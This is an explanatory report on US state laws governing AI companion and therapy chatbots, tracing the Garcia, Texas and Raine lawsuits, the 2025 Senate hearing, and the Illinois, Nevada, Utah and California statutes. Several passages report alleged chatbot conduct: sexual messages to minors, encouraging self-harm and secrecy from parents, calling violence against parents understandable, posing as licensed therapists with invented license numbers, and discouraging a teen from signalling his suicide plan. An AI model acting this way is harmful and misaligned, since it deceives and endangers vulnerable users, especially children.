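# Ashley Belanger and the state laws on AI companion chatbots

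## Belanger's coverage and the lawsuits that preceded the laws, 2024 to September 2025

Ashley Belanger is a senior technology reporter at Ars Technica, an American technology news site. MIT, where she belonged to the science writing program's class of 2020, also lists a Knight Science Journalism Project fellowship in 2020–2021. In the autumn of 2025 her subjects included companion chatbots and the efforts of parents and lawmakers to hold their makers to account. A companion chatbot is an AI system that talks in a human-like way, can meet a user's social needs and can keep up a relationship over many conversations. Three of her articles bear on the subject:

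- "After child's trauma, chatbot maker allegedly forced mom to arbitration for $100 payout" (September 17, 2025), which came out the day after a Senate hearing on chatbots.
- "To shield kids, California hikes fake nude fines to $250K max" (October 13, 2025), which came out the day California's governor signed SB 243, the state's companion chatbot law.
- "Senators move to keep Big Tech's creepy companion bots away from kids" (October 28, 2025), which coincided with the GUARD Act, a federal bill.

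The research tools block Belanger's Ars Technica articles, so this report describes them only by title and date. The research did not examine authors who cite her or whether she covered Illinois's August 2025 limits on AI therapy, so the list may well be incomplete. The facts below come from court records, testimony and other outlets.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In October 2024 Megan Garcia, a lawyer in Florida, sued Character Technologies, the company behind the Character.AI app; its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas; and Google. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February. The suit was the first wrongful death case against an AI chatbot company, according to *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders*, a case page by Tech Justice Law, one of the two legal groups that represent the parents.

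The fullest account of the case is the *Order* (2025) in which the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled on the defendants' motions to dismiss. When ruling on such a motion, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether the law would then offer a remedy. The account below is therefore Garcia's version, which no court had tested against evidence.

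Sewell downloaded Character.AI in April 2023, when the app was still rated for ages 12 and up. Its users talk with "Characters", which imitate fictional people, celebrities or professionals. He talked mostly with two Characters from *Game of Thrones*. The conversations became romantic and sexual, and messages from one Character asked him to stay faithful to it. Garcia alleged that he came to depend on the app within a couple of months. He withdrew to his room, quit the basketball team, and wrote in a journal that he felt he loved one Character and could not go a day without it. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, and blamed social media. Moments before his death, he received a message from a Character urging him to "come home" to it.

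Garcia attributed all this to the app's design. The Characters stuttered, typed "Uhm" and showed an ellipsis while composing a reply, like a person on a messaging app. Many insisted they were real people when users asked, and some had labels such as "Psychologist" or "Therapist". The app did not verify users' ages, had no adequate way to report problems and did not let users block indecent content.

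Garcia's main legal theory was strict product liability, which makes a manufacturer liable for a defective product without proof of carelessness. She applied it to the app's design and to a failure to warn, and added claims for negligence, wrongful death, unjust enrichment, intentional infliction of emotional distress and deceptive trade practices. Google had not released the app, so she needed further grounds to sue it. She argued that the underlying model began at Google, where the two founders had built an earlier conversational model called LaMDA, and that Google knowingly helped by supplying the specialized computing the app ran on. In August 2024 Google had also licensed the technology in a $2.7 billion deal and rehired both founders.

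The defendants argued that the First Amendment barred every claim because users have a right to receive the Characters' messages. They also argued that the app was a service, not a product, and that they owed Sewell no legal duty. Futurism reported that Google had told Reuters that it and Character.AI were "entirely separate" and that it had not designed or managed any part of the app. Character.AI's spokesperson pointed to safety updates that followed the lawsuit.

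### The ruling on speech and products

On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway let nearly all of the case go forward. What she said about the First Amendment drew the most attention, and people have often overstated it.

Conway first held that a company may invoke its users' rights. The Supreme Court had once let a beer vendor argue on behalf of the young men the law barred her from selling to, and Conway thought Character Technologies was in a similar position. Her holding left open whether the Characters' output is speech.

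On that point, the defendants compared the Characters to video game characters and to other people on social media, because courts protect interactions with both. Conway answered that the defendants had to explain *how* a chatbot resembles those media, and in particular whether its output expresses anything. She wrote that they had failed to explain why words that a language model strings together are speech. She cited Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurrence in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court case on social media. Barrett had contrasted an algorithm that carries out its owner's decision to exclude a message with an AI tool that decides for itself which posts are hateful, and had wondered whether any human makes an expressive choice when the tool decides. Conway thought Character.AI's output was more like the work of such a tool, so she was "not prepared to hold" that it is speech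 "at this stage".

So Conway declined to decide whether the chatbots' output is speech. She agreed with the defendants that the intent test Garcia's lawyers proposed comes from a separate doctrine about expressive conduct, so Tech Justice Law overstates her ruling when it says she concluded that chatbot output lacks the human intent that speech requires. She wrote only of users' "purported" right to receive the chatbots' speech, but a wire report on Middle Tennessee State University's website says she found that they do have that right. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case page by the free-speech group FIRE, calls her analysis cursory. The complaint is partly fair, since she found the defendants' analogies undeveloped and did little to develop them herself. But her finding also means that a better-argued motion could have reopened the question.

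The ruling on products is less famous and probably more useful to anyone drafting a law. Courts generally refuse to treat words and ideas as products, and Conway followed that rule. She separated the content, which was what the Characters wrote about sex and suicide, from the design choices, which were the missing age check, the missing reporting tools, the human mannerisms and the lack of a filter. She held that Character.AI is a product so far as Garcia's claims arise from its design, since the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged defects.

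Conway also held that a company that releases something with a foreseeable risk of harm, and can control that risk, has a duty to reduce it. She dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, because such a claim normally requires physical contact and the conduct was aimed at Sewell, not his mother. In the surviving claims, Garcia alleged that her son believed the Characters were real, but not that he believed the therapist Characters were licensed.

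### Settlement and bankruptcy

In January 2026 Google and Character Technologies agreed to settle the case before trial, along with suits in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to Axios' *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026). The Associated Press (2026) reported that the court papers disclosed no terms and that judges still had to approve the agreements. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* reports that the Florida court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the settlement or to reopen the case for good cause. These reports do not establish that the parties completed the settlement, and they contain no finding about what caused Sewell's death.

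On October 12, 2026, Character.AI announced that it had entered Chapter 11 bankruptcy to sell itself under court supervision. The Character.AI team's *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) cites "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds", which leaves unclear how much the lawsuits contributed. On December 2, the team named the winning bidders in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC bid more than $32 million in cash and other consideration for the platform, and Disney is paying $20 million for a license to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims. State regulators opposed the sale ahead of a December court hearing, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026), which lists 21 million user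 accounts among the assets.

### The Texas families' suit

Families in Texas sued Character Technologies in December 2024. An East Texas mother who testified to the Senate as "Jane Doe" gave the most detailed public account of the harm they alleged. She said she had sued the company, its founders and Google the previous fall. *Transcript* (Lima-Strong, 2025), a record of the hearing for Tech Policy Press, describes her suit as one of the first product liability cases over AI.

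Doe's son, who has autism, downloaded Character.AI in 2023, when Apple's App Store rated it for ages 12 and up. Within months, she said, he had daily panic attacks, stopped eating and bathing, lost 20 pounds and began harming himself. She later found conversations in which chatbots sent him sexual messages, encouraged self-harm, advised him to hide it from his parents and told him that killing them would be an understandable response to limits on his screen time. The family had set such limits, used parental controls and kept him off social media. At the time of the hearing, he was living in a treatment center.

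Senator Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican who chaired the hearing, displayed some of the messages. They are strong evidence of what the chatbots wrote. The claim that the chatbots caused Doe's son to harm himself depends more on timing. Doe said he first harmed himself when a chatbot introduced the idea.

Character Technologies responded by moving the dispute out of court. According to Doe, the company argued that her son had accepted a contract at 15 that required arbitration and capped its liability at $100, then refused to take part in the arbitration it had forced. Hawley spoke of the company "offering" her $100, and she agreed with that description, though her prepared statement describes a cap on liability, not an offer. This is evidently the dispute in the headline of Belanger's September 17 article. No company representative was present to respond. The January 2026 agreement also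 covered litigation in Texas.

### Raine v. OpenAI

The third lawsuit concerned ChatGPT, a general-purpose assistant. In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine of Orange County, California, sued OpenAI for wrongful death and product liability over their son Adam, who had died by suicide that April at age 16. Adam had first used ChatGPT for homework.

Matthew Raine told the Senate, in Lima-Strong's transcript, that the chatbot became a confidant and then a "suicide coach". It told Adam that it knew him better than his brother did. When Adam considered leaving a sign that might lead his family to step in, it advised him not to. Over six months, by Raine's count, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did. If the count is right, it weakens the defense that the system merely followed the user's lead, and it suggests that OpenAI had ample material to detect a crisis. Raine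 also said OpenAI had squeezed months of safety testing for GPT-4o, the model Adam used, into one week to beat competitors to market.

According to Raine, OpenAI acknowledged flaws in its systems on the day the family sued and promised improvements, which it wanted 120 days to make. He asked the company to guarantee that ChatGPT was safe or withdraw GPT-4o. The January 2026 settlement was not part of this case, because its corporate parties were Google and Character Technologies.

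The Raine suit also makes it harder to define a companion chatbot. Adam treated ChatGPT as a companion even though it wasn't marketed as one, so a law that covered only chatbots marketed as companions would miss the conduct his parents described.

### The Senate hearing of September 16, 2025

The three parents testified together before the Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism. Hawley had invited Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and executives from other companies, but they declined. The witnesses were under oath, but their accounts faced much less scrutiny than they would have at a trial.

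Garcia (2025), in *Testimony of Megan Garcia*, said that when her son spoke of suicide, the chatbot never told him that it was not human and that he should talk to someone who could help. She also said she had never read his last messages because Character Technologies claimed them as trade secrets. She asked Congress for a ban on romantic or sensual output to children, age assurance, safety testing, and crisis protocols, which are procedures for responding to talk of suicide or self-harm that include referral to a crisis service. She also asked Congress to give parents access to their children's data and to protect the states' product liability and consumer protection laws.

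Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, said that three in four teenagers had used AI companions, while 37% of parents knew that their children were using AI. The group had also tested Meta's chatbot with accounts that posed as 14-year-olds. Even when the testers referred plainly to suicide, only about one conversation in five led to appropriate help. Torney gave no sample size in his opening statement, so the fraction suggests that the chatbot was unreliable but is weak evidence of how often it failed. Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association said adolescents might be especially vulnerable because puberty makes them hypersensitive to positive social feedback before they can easily stop themselves from seeking more of it, and chatbots agree with nearly everything. He urged Congress to ban chatbots from passing as psychologists and to require clear,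 persistent notice that the user is talking to an AI.

The senators were mostly interested in the right to sue. Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, promoted a bill that would let people bring federal claims against AI companies over harm from their systems. Such a provision, called a private right of action, lets an injured person go to court without waiting for the government. Hawley said the companies would not change "until they are subject to a jury".

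### The alleged failures

The lawsuits and the testimony yield five alleged failures against which to check the laws:

- No crisis response. Garcia said Character.AI never directed her son to human help, and Raine said ChatGPT drew his son further in.
- Sexual content with minors, which both Garcia and Doe alleged against Character.AI.
- Designs that foster dependence, such as human mannerisms, constant validation and discouragement from confiding in family.
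- Bots posing as therapists, some of them with claims to a license.
- Weak age checks on an app that its store listing presented as suitable from the age of 12.

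## Illinois restricts AI therapy, August 2025

On August 1, 2025, about six weeks before the parents testified, Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act (HB 1806). The act addresses one of the failures the parents described, bots that pose as therapists, by extending the rules on who may practice a licensed profession. Both chambers had passed it by May 30, according to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, and no legislator voted against it.

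### The text of the act

The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054* contains a rule for everyone and a rule for therapists, which press summaries tend to conflate. Under the first, no person or company may "provide, advertise, or otherwise offer" therapy to the public in Illinois, including through internet-based AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The act defines therapy as services to diagnose, treat or improve someone's mental or behavioral health.

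The rule for therapists lets them use AI for administrative work, such as scheduling and billing, and for "supplementary support", such as preparing therapy notes or finding referrals, as long as they take full responsibility for the results. A therapist who wants this support for a recorded or transcribed session must first tell the client in writing what the AI is for and get consent. Accepting general terms of use does not count as consent. Therapists may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, hold therapeutic conversations with clients, or detect emotions or mental states.

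AI may draft a treatment plan if the therapist reviews and approves it, but it may not detect emotions, even with the therapist's review and approval. In *An Illinois AI therapy ban*, the blogger levon003 suspects that the ban on detecting emotions rules out some tools that analyze session transcripts, and perhaps the moderation filters in online communities that clinicians run.

The list of licensed professionals includes psychologists, social workers and music therapists but not physicians, so the limits on therapists' use of AI don't apply to psychiatrists. Read literally, the general rule would also bar psychiatrists from offering therapy, which the legislature almost certainly didn't intend.

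The act exempts religious counseling, peer support and self-help materials that do not purport to offer therapy. Religious counseling has to come from clergy or other religious leaders, and peer support from individuals with "lived experience" of mental illness or recovery. A chatbot is neither, which weighs against levon003's view that spiritual chatbots stay legal and that language models may still write peer support. A software company's best option is the self-help exemption.

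The Illinois Department of Financial and Professional Regulation (IDFPR), which licenses the state's professionals, investigates violations. After a hearing, it can impose a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, depending on the degree of harm and the circumstances. The act contains no private right of action, so a family like the Garcias could not sue under it.

### One message to three products

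Suppose an adult in Chicago types the same message into three products, saying that she has not slept in days, cries constantly and no longer sees the point of anything. Each sends a sympathetic reply and suggests a breathing exercise.

The act plainly covers a bot sold as a therapist. The bot's maker broke the law by advertising it, before she sent it any messages. A disclaimer that the bot is not human would not protect the maker, because the act has no exception for disclosure.

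A wellness app that only plays recorded meditations almost certainly falls under the self-help exemption. Axios' *Illinois blocks AI from being your therapist* likewise gives the meditation app Calm as an example of what remains legal. Whether the exemption covers an app with a chatbot is much less clear. A reply written for a particular user looks more like a service than like "materials", and a company that promises to lift a user's mood is arguably offering to improve their mental health. On the other hand, the company has not called anything it offers therapy. levon003 admits to not knowing where therapy ends and self-help begins.

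The act probably doesn't cover the general assistant, though the text leaves some doubt. An assistant sold for homework and email is outside the act if "provided to" refers to the company's purpose, but the sympathetic reply could count as therapy if the phrase refers to what the assistant does in a given conversation. The act defines "therapeutic communication" to include offering empathy to someone in distress, but only in a clinical or professional setting, and it uses the term only in the provisions on therapists. The reading based on the company's purpose therefore looks better. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, also reads the act this way in IGPA's *Q&A with Sara Gerke*, where she notes that patients can still turn to ChatGPT for conversations that resemble therapy. On that reading, the act would not have covered Adam Raine's conversations even if he had lived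 in Illinois.

The act also does not require any of the three products to direct the woman to a crisis line. It requires no crisis protocol or age checks and has no special rules for minors.

### Nevada's ban and Utah's disclosure rule

Nevada's governor signed a similar ban on AI therapy, AB 406, on June 5, before Illinois acted, though Illinois is often called the first state to ban it. Nevada forbids AI providers to offer systems programmed to do what would count as professional mental health care if a person did it, according to DLA Piper's *A legislative and enforcement outlook for mental health chatbots* (2025). Providers also may not represent that their systems can give such care.

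Nevada's test depends on what the maker built, so it excludes a general assistant more clearly than the Illinois definition does. It may also cover a counseling chatbot whose maker calls it a self-care tool. Fines run up to $15,000 per violation. According to *U.S. states are all over the map* (Lopopolo, 2026), Nevada also bars school counselors, psychologists and social workers from using AI in their mental health work, but lets them use it for scheduling and notes.

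Utah permits mental-health chatbots, meaning chatbots that companies offer for therapy or that users would reasonably believe provide it. Under HB 452, signed in March 2025, such a chatbot must identify itself as AI before a user starts, again after a week's absence, and whenever the user asks. The company may not sell users' health information or messages, or use what they type to choose advertisements. Fines can reach $2,500 per violation, and courts can impose penalties of up to $5,000.

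A company that writes a thorough safety policy and files it with the state also gains a defense against claims that it practiced therapy without a license. The bot sold as a therapist could therefore legally answer the woman's message in Salt Lake City, as long as it had told her it was a bot. Lopopolo describes this as counting on users to look out for themselves, which is hard for someone in the woman's condition.

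### Licensing and the lawsuits

Garcia's lawsuit could have influenced the Illinois law, since Representative Bob Morgan introduced the bill in January 2025, three months after Garcia sued. The Raines sued only after Pritzker had signed it, so their case could not have influenced it.

Nearly everything else points to professional licensing. The act's stated purpose is to ensure that "qualified, licensed, or certified professionals" deliver therapy and to protect consumers from unqualified providers, including unregulated AI. The synopsis of the original bill, in the Illinois General Assembly's *HB1806* (2025), already opens with the rule that only licensed professionals may offer therapy, but without the clause about internet-based AI that the final version adds.

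The official account of the act's origins, in IDFPR's *Gov. Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025), is similar. The department credits the act to its own work with legislators and the Illinois chapter of the National Association of Social Workers. It cites a 2024 legislative hearing and a news report of a therapy chatbot that recommended "a small hit of meth" to a fictional former addict. It mentions concern for children, but none of the lawsuits. It also lists protecting the jobs of the state's behavioral health providers as a benefit of the act.

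Kyle Hillman, the social workers' lobbyist, told Axios that if someone opened a corner shop and claimed to be a clinical social worker, the department would soon shut it down, yet an algorithm could do the same work unregulated.

Morgan came closest to the language of the lawsuits. In a statement that Capitol Fax's *It's a law* (2025) reproduces, he spoke of "horror stories" in which AI pretended to be a licensed therapist and pushed people in crisis toward dangerous, "even lethal", behavior. He named no case. He may have had Garcia's in mind, since her complaint included Characters labeled as therapists, but the wrong he described was still that AI falsely claimed to be licensed.

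Consumer groups made that claim the center of a complaint in the summer of 2025. According to Consumer Federation of America's *Illinois Passes Commonsense Controls on Use of AI in Mental Health Care* (2025), the federation and its allies asked the Federal Trade Commission, and the attorneys general and licensing boards of every state, to investigate Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio. They alleged that therapist characters on these platforms impersonated licensed professionals, invented license numbers and falsely promised confidentiality. The legislature had already passed HB 1806, so the complaint could not have prompted it, but it does suggest that licensing had become a common basis for challenging these products, separate from the wrongful death suits. The suits may have added urgency in Illinois, but the act's purpose, main backers and method came from licensing.

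### Ash and Earkick

The makers of two apps responded in opposite ways. Ash's maker, which marketed the app as the "first AI designed for therapy", stopped letting people in Illinois set up profiles. At first it told them only that the state was still working out its policies. By October, according to Shastri (2025) in *People are talking to this AI startup’s cartoon panda*, it was urging users to email their legislators about "misguided legislation" that, it said, had banned Ash and left unregulated chatbots free to cause harm.

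Earkick, which makes a chatbot, stayed in Illinois and changed its wording. Its chief executive, Karin Andrea Stephan, told Shastri that the company had at first avoided the word "therapist", then embraced it when users wrote it in their reviews, because the word helped the app show up in searches. In late September 2025 Earkick dropped the therapeutic language again, changing the description on its website from "empathetic AI counselor" to "chatbot for self care".

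Shastri reports no change in what the panda does. It can suggest that a user see a therapist, and users can set up a button that calls someone they trust, but Stephan said it was never designed to prevent suicide. If the new label is enough to satisfy Illinois, the act has made Earkick's advertising more honest but its conversations no safer. It is unclear whether the label is enough, and Stephan called the law "very muddy".

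### Objections and replies

Critics object that the law limits access to care when therapists are scarce, prices are high and insurance coverage is uneven. Nicholas Jacobson, a clinical psychologist at Dartmouth, told Shastri that the traditional system "is really failing folks" and that Illinois gives developers no clear way to show that an app is safe and effective. His team had run the first known randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment. People with anxiety, depression or eating disorders who used the chatbot, Therabot, had meaningfully milder symptoms after eight weeks than people who did not.

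Hillman replied that not everyone who feels sad needs a therapist, and that offering a bot to people with serious illness or suicidal thoughts because of a workforce shortage is "such a privileged position". He has a point about the products on sale, since a person monitored every Therabot conversation in the trial and stepped in when a reply was harmful. But Illinois forbids therapists to let AI communicate therapeutically with clients at all, so even a licensed clinician who supervised every message apparently could not offer Therabot as treatment. Banning only unsupervised AI therapy would have addressed Hillman's worry and still allowed Jacobson to offer Therabot under supervision.

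Rinehart (2025), in *Illinois Bans AI Therapy. Questions about Enforcement Remain*, is among those who complain that the definitions are vague. He asks how regulators should treat meditation apps that reduce stress or journals that track moods, and he suspects economic protectionism behind the department's remark about jobs. Morgan, the law's sponsor, responded in the department's announcement that people in Illinois would keep their "relaxation and calming apps". His assurance settles the easy cases but does little for a conversational product like Earkick, and it does not bind the department. Regulators and supporters told Shastri that they were open to changes.

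Critics also object that the act leaves out general chatbots, which many people use for therapy and which were involved in some of the worst reported cases. Ash made this point in the notice, as did Gerke, who still considered the act an important first step. Supporters describe a narrower aim. Mario Treto Jr., who heads IDFPR, told Shastri that the goal was to make sure only licensed therapists do therapy. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told Axios that professions deserve protection from misrepresentation because false claims of expertise put the public at risk. This is a fair defense of a licensing law, but it means accepting that a company can avoid the act by making no claims about therapy, even if people use its chatbot for that purpose.

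### Enforcement and the states that followed

News outlets do not appear to have reported any fine under the Illinois act by December 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's status page for HB 1806 lists no action after the signing, though an amendment would normally come in a separate bill. The visible effects so far have come from companies' own decisions. Gerke doubted that a $10,000 fine would deter a large company, but took the departure of some apps as a sign that the act was working.

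Five more states passed related laws in 2026. The dates below come from *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026), except where the table notes a conflict with *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026), a survey by an app maker.

| State | Enacted | In force | Main rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee | April 1 | July 1 | No AI that presents itself as a qualified mental health professional |
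| Maine | April 13 | July 29 | No AI therapy without a licensed professional |
| Colorado | June 3 | August 12 | No AI therapy chatbots; limits on therapists' use of AI |
| Vermont | June 17 | June 17 | No independent delivery of mental health services by AI |
| Rhode Island | June 22 | January 1, 2027 (June 22, 2026, according to Moen) | No therapy without a licensed professional; limits on therapists' use of AI |

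These states, along with Illinois and Nevada, are the seven listed in Ruder's *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (2026). Tennessee regulates how AI presents itself, so "ban" overstates its law. Unlike Illinois, Tennessee gives injured people a private right of action. It also sets a civil penalty of $5,000 per violation, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *6 states regulating AI in mental health*. Idaho has a similar rule against chatbots that pose as mental health professionals, according to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots*.

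California's legislature passed SB 903, which closely resembled the Illinois act, by 74 votes to 1 in the Assembly and 40 to 0 in the Senate. The governor vetoed it on September 30, 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026).

Pennsylvania has tried the licensing argument under existing law. In May 2026 it sued Character.AI under its Medical Practice Act, after a chatbot named "Emilie" told a state investigator that it was a psychiatrist and gave a license number the state says is invalid. *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026) reports that characters on five other companion apps, including Replika and Talkie, later gave Spotlight PA false Pennsylvania medical license numbers. The reporter had picked or created doctor characters and prompted them for the numbers, so the test is better evidence of missing safeguards than of how often ordinary users meet a fake doctor.

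## California passes SB 243, January to October 2025

California's SB 243 covers companion chatbots whatever their makers call them, while the Illinois act covers a chatbot only when someone offers it as therapy. State Senator Steve Padilla, a San Diego Democrat, introduced the bill on January 30, 2025, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on October 13. By then, amendments had removed its limits on addictive design and its requirement for outside audits, and several early supporters had withdrawn their backing.

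### The lawsuits behind the bill

Shortly after introducing the bill, Padilla made a statement recounting Sewell Setzer's death, his mother Garcia's lawsuit and the "come home" message (Symon, 2025, *Bill to Limit Youth Chatbot Usage Gains Support In The Senate*). He also mentioned a bot that told a 10-year-old girl in 2021 to touch a penny to the exposed prongs of a plug.

The Texas litigation appears in *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis for an April 8 hearing. The staff quoted accounts of Sewell's last conversation and of a Texas teenager whose story matches Jane Doe's testimony about her son. Padilla wrote in the analysis that the Florida death had made it "evident just how dangerous this technology can be for children". The staff cited newspapers rather than court papers, and Judge Conway did not rule until May, so the committee was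 relying on allegations. It approved the bill 12 to 0.

The Raine case did not prompt SB 243, because the full Senate and two Assembly committees had already approved the bill when news of the suit broke on August 26. Padilla then wrote to every member of the legislature about Adam Raine, according to his office's *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*. The Senate had passed the bill 28 to 5 in June, and it approved the final version 33 to 3 on September 11, a day after the Assembly voted 59 to 1, according to the history in Plural Policy's *SB 243* (2025). The case may have won votes, but legislators had also weakened the bill on September 4, which would have made it easier to support.

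### The April version and the enacted text

The table compares the version in the April analysis with the law as signed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025).

| Subject | April 2025 | Enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Addictive design | Reasonable steps to prevent unpredictable rewards and encouragement of more use | No provision |
| Notice that the chatbot is not human | All users, at the start and every three hours | Any user, if a reasonable person would be misled; known minors always, with reminders every three hours |
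| Suicide and self-harm | Protocol for responding to users, with crisis referrals | Protocol for preventing such content, with crisis referrals |
| Sexual content | No provision | Reasonable measures to protect known minors |
| Annual reports | Detections of suicidal ideation, and times the chatbot raised the subject | Crisis referrals issued, and descriptions of protocols |
| Audits | Regular, by a third party | No provision |
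| Lawsuits by injured people | Allowed | Allowed |

The April version of the bill would have required operators, the companies that offer these platforms in California, to report how often their chatbots brought up suicide. Matthew Raine gave the Senate a similar count for ChatGPT's conversations with his son. Under the enacted law, operators count only the referrals they issue. A low count could mean that few users were in danger or that the system missed most of those who were, and no outside auditor will check.

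### Free-speech objections

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil liberties group, argued that the bill would not survive a First Amendment challenge. Courts apply strict scrutiny to laws that regulate speech because of its content, which means the state must have a compelling interest and restrict no more speech than necessary. EFF said the ban on unpredictable rewards failed this test because it covered all users, including adults, and because nobody had shown that chatbot addiction was serious enough to justify it. EFF's argument depends on a chatbot's output being speech, a question Conway declined to decide in Garcia's case.

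EFF accepted that the state probably has a compelling interest in preventing suicide, but it objected that the crisis protocol was vague. The bill required a protocol "including, but not limited to" a referral, so an operator could not tell what else it had to do. EFF also thought the warning that companion chatbots may not suit some minors was overbroad, because it presumed that all such chatbots pose risks.

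The California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics defended the reward ban, writing that other digital products had long used unpredictable rewards to keep people engaged, often harming their mental health. The September amendments removed the ban but left the open-ended protocol and the warning in place. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 243* (2025), the last analysis before the final vote, still lists EFF as an opponent. But in the letter it quotes, EFF objects to the deleted reward ban, so the letter is weak evidence of what EFF thought of the final text.

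The California Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025) also warned that requiring operators to count users' statements about suicide in their reports might raise the same legal problem as an earlier California law. That law made social media companies report how they moderated hate speech and other disputed categories, and a federal appeals court blocked parts of it in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). The analysis added that the state's interest was stronger in SB 243 and the duty narrower. Padilla was willing to refine the language. Counting an operator's own referrals instead of users' statements probably reduces the legal risk, but it also provides much less information. Committee staff expected courts to uphold the required notices, because states have more room to require accurate, uncontroversial disclosures.

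### The dispute over scope

A coalition led by TechNet, a technology trade group, and the California Chamber of Commerce objected mainly to the definition of a companion chatbot, complaining that it covered general-purpose AI, which was less likely to fool anyone. It asked whether a mock job interview would meet a user's "social needs", and whether a model that draws on earlier queries "sustains a relationship".

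Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied in *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025) that people form strong attachments to general-purpose systems, citing a woman who had fallen in love with ChatGPT. They took "social needs" to mean the need to belong, which people usually meet through friends, partners and family, so a mock interview would not normally count. They thought memory of past conversations mattered because it lets a chatbot build rapport. They added that the bill was about harmful attachment, whether or not the user mistook the chatbot for a person.

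The amendments gave each side something. The core of the definition, which stayed word for word, depends on what a system is capable of, so it probably covers ChatGPT, including conversations like Adam Raine's. But the notice for adults now depends on whether a reasonable person would be misled, which reflects the industry's view that the problem is users being misled. An adult who knows her companion is software but has come to depend on it need not receive any reminder.

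The coalition also complained about the cost of audits and warned that special notices for minors would force companies to verify ages. The committee's staff had defended audits as a way to stop companies "grading their own homework", but the amendments removed them. The amendments also added duties toward minors, but only those the operator already knows are minors.

### Supporters leave and opponents soften

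Common Sense Media, the Tech Oversight Project and the pediatricians withdrew their support days before the final votes (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills*). The pediatricians feared that the bill would "mislead parents and users into believing they are safeguarded when they are not". Tech Oversight objected to the loss of audits, the weaker notices, the delay in reporting and new exemptions for video games and smart speakers, in a letter reproduced in the California Legislature's *SB 243 (Padilla and Becker)* (2025).

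The complaint about exemptions is the weakest of these, because the law still covers products that behave like companions. A video game bot is exempt only if it sticks to the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct. A smart speaker is exempt only if it does not sustain a relationship or produce output likely to stir emotion.

Some industry groups came to prefer SB 243 to AB 1064, a stricter bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. Adam Kovacevich, who heads the Chamber of Progress, a trade group that Google, Apple and Amazon help fund, called Padilla's bill "practical, targeted, and workable". TechNet still objected to both bills. Two people told Lima-Strong that the governor's office had been consulted on the amendments, and Padilla said he had worked "very collaboratively" with it. He defended the compromise by arguing that without the governor's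 signature there would be no protections at all.

### The duties in the enacted law

SB 243 took effect on January 1, 2026. Apart from the exemptions for games and speakers, it excludes bots used *only* for purposes such as customer service, business operations, productivity or technical assistance. This exclusion may not cover a general assistant, since a person may use the same product for both homework and companionship.

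Operators must tell users that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise think it human. They must also warn users that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors. The April version required the first notice at the start of each interaction, but the law as passed does not specify when it must appear.

Operators may let a chatbot engage with users only if they maintain a protocol for preventing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm. The protocol must refer users who express such thoughts to a hotline or text line, and operators must publish its details online. After the signing, Garcia said in a release from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla that the law would stop companion chatbots from discussing suicide with children and vulnerable people. But the law only requires a protocol for preventing such content and does not guarantee that it will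 work. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) notes a risk to privacy, because operators may have to monitor and keep sensitive conversations to detect a crisis.

If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must tell them they are talking to AI and, by default, remind them at least every three hours to take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or "directly stating that the minor should engage in sexually explicit conduct". Garcia and Doe complained of sexual messages, and this wording could leave out a written role-play that never directly urges the child to do anything.

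From July 1, 2027, operators must report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will publish the data. The reports must cover the previous year's crisis referrals and the protocols for handling suicidal ideation, and must exclude personal information. Operators must measure suicidal ideation using "evidence-based methods", but the law does not define that phrase.

### What three missed reminders would cost

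A person who suffers "injury in fact" because of a violation of the law can sue for a court order, attorney's fees and either actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The law names no state agency to enforce it.

Suppose a 15-year-old has told an app her age, so its operator knows she is a minor. She talks to its companion chatbot for ten hours without stopping. The operator must send her reminders after three, six and nine hours, but a software fault blocks all three. That night she has a severe panic attack, and her parents spend $1,800 on treatment.

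The law does not specify whether each missed reminder is a separate violation or the whole session counts as one. If each reminder counts separately, the statutory amount is $3,000, which exceeds her actual damages of $1,800, so she would recover $3,000 plus fees. If the session is one violation, the statutory amount is $1,000, and she would recover the $1,800 instead.

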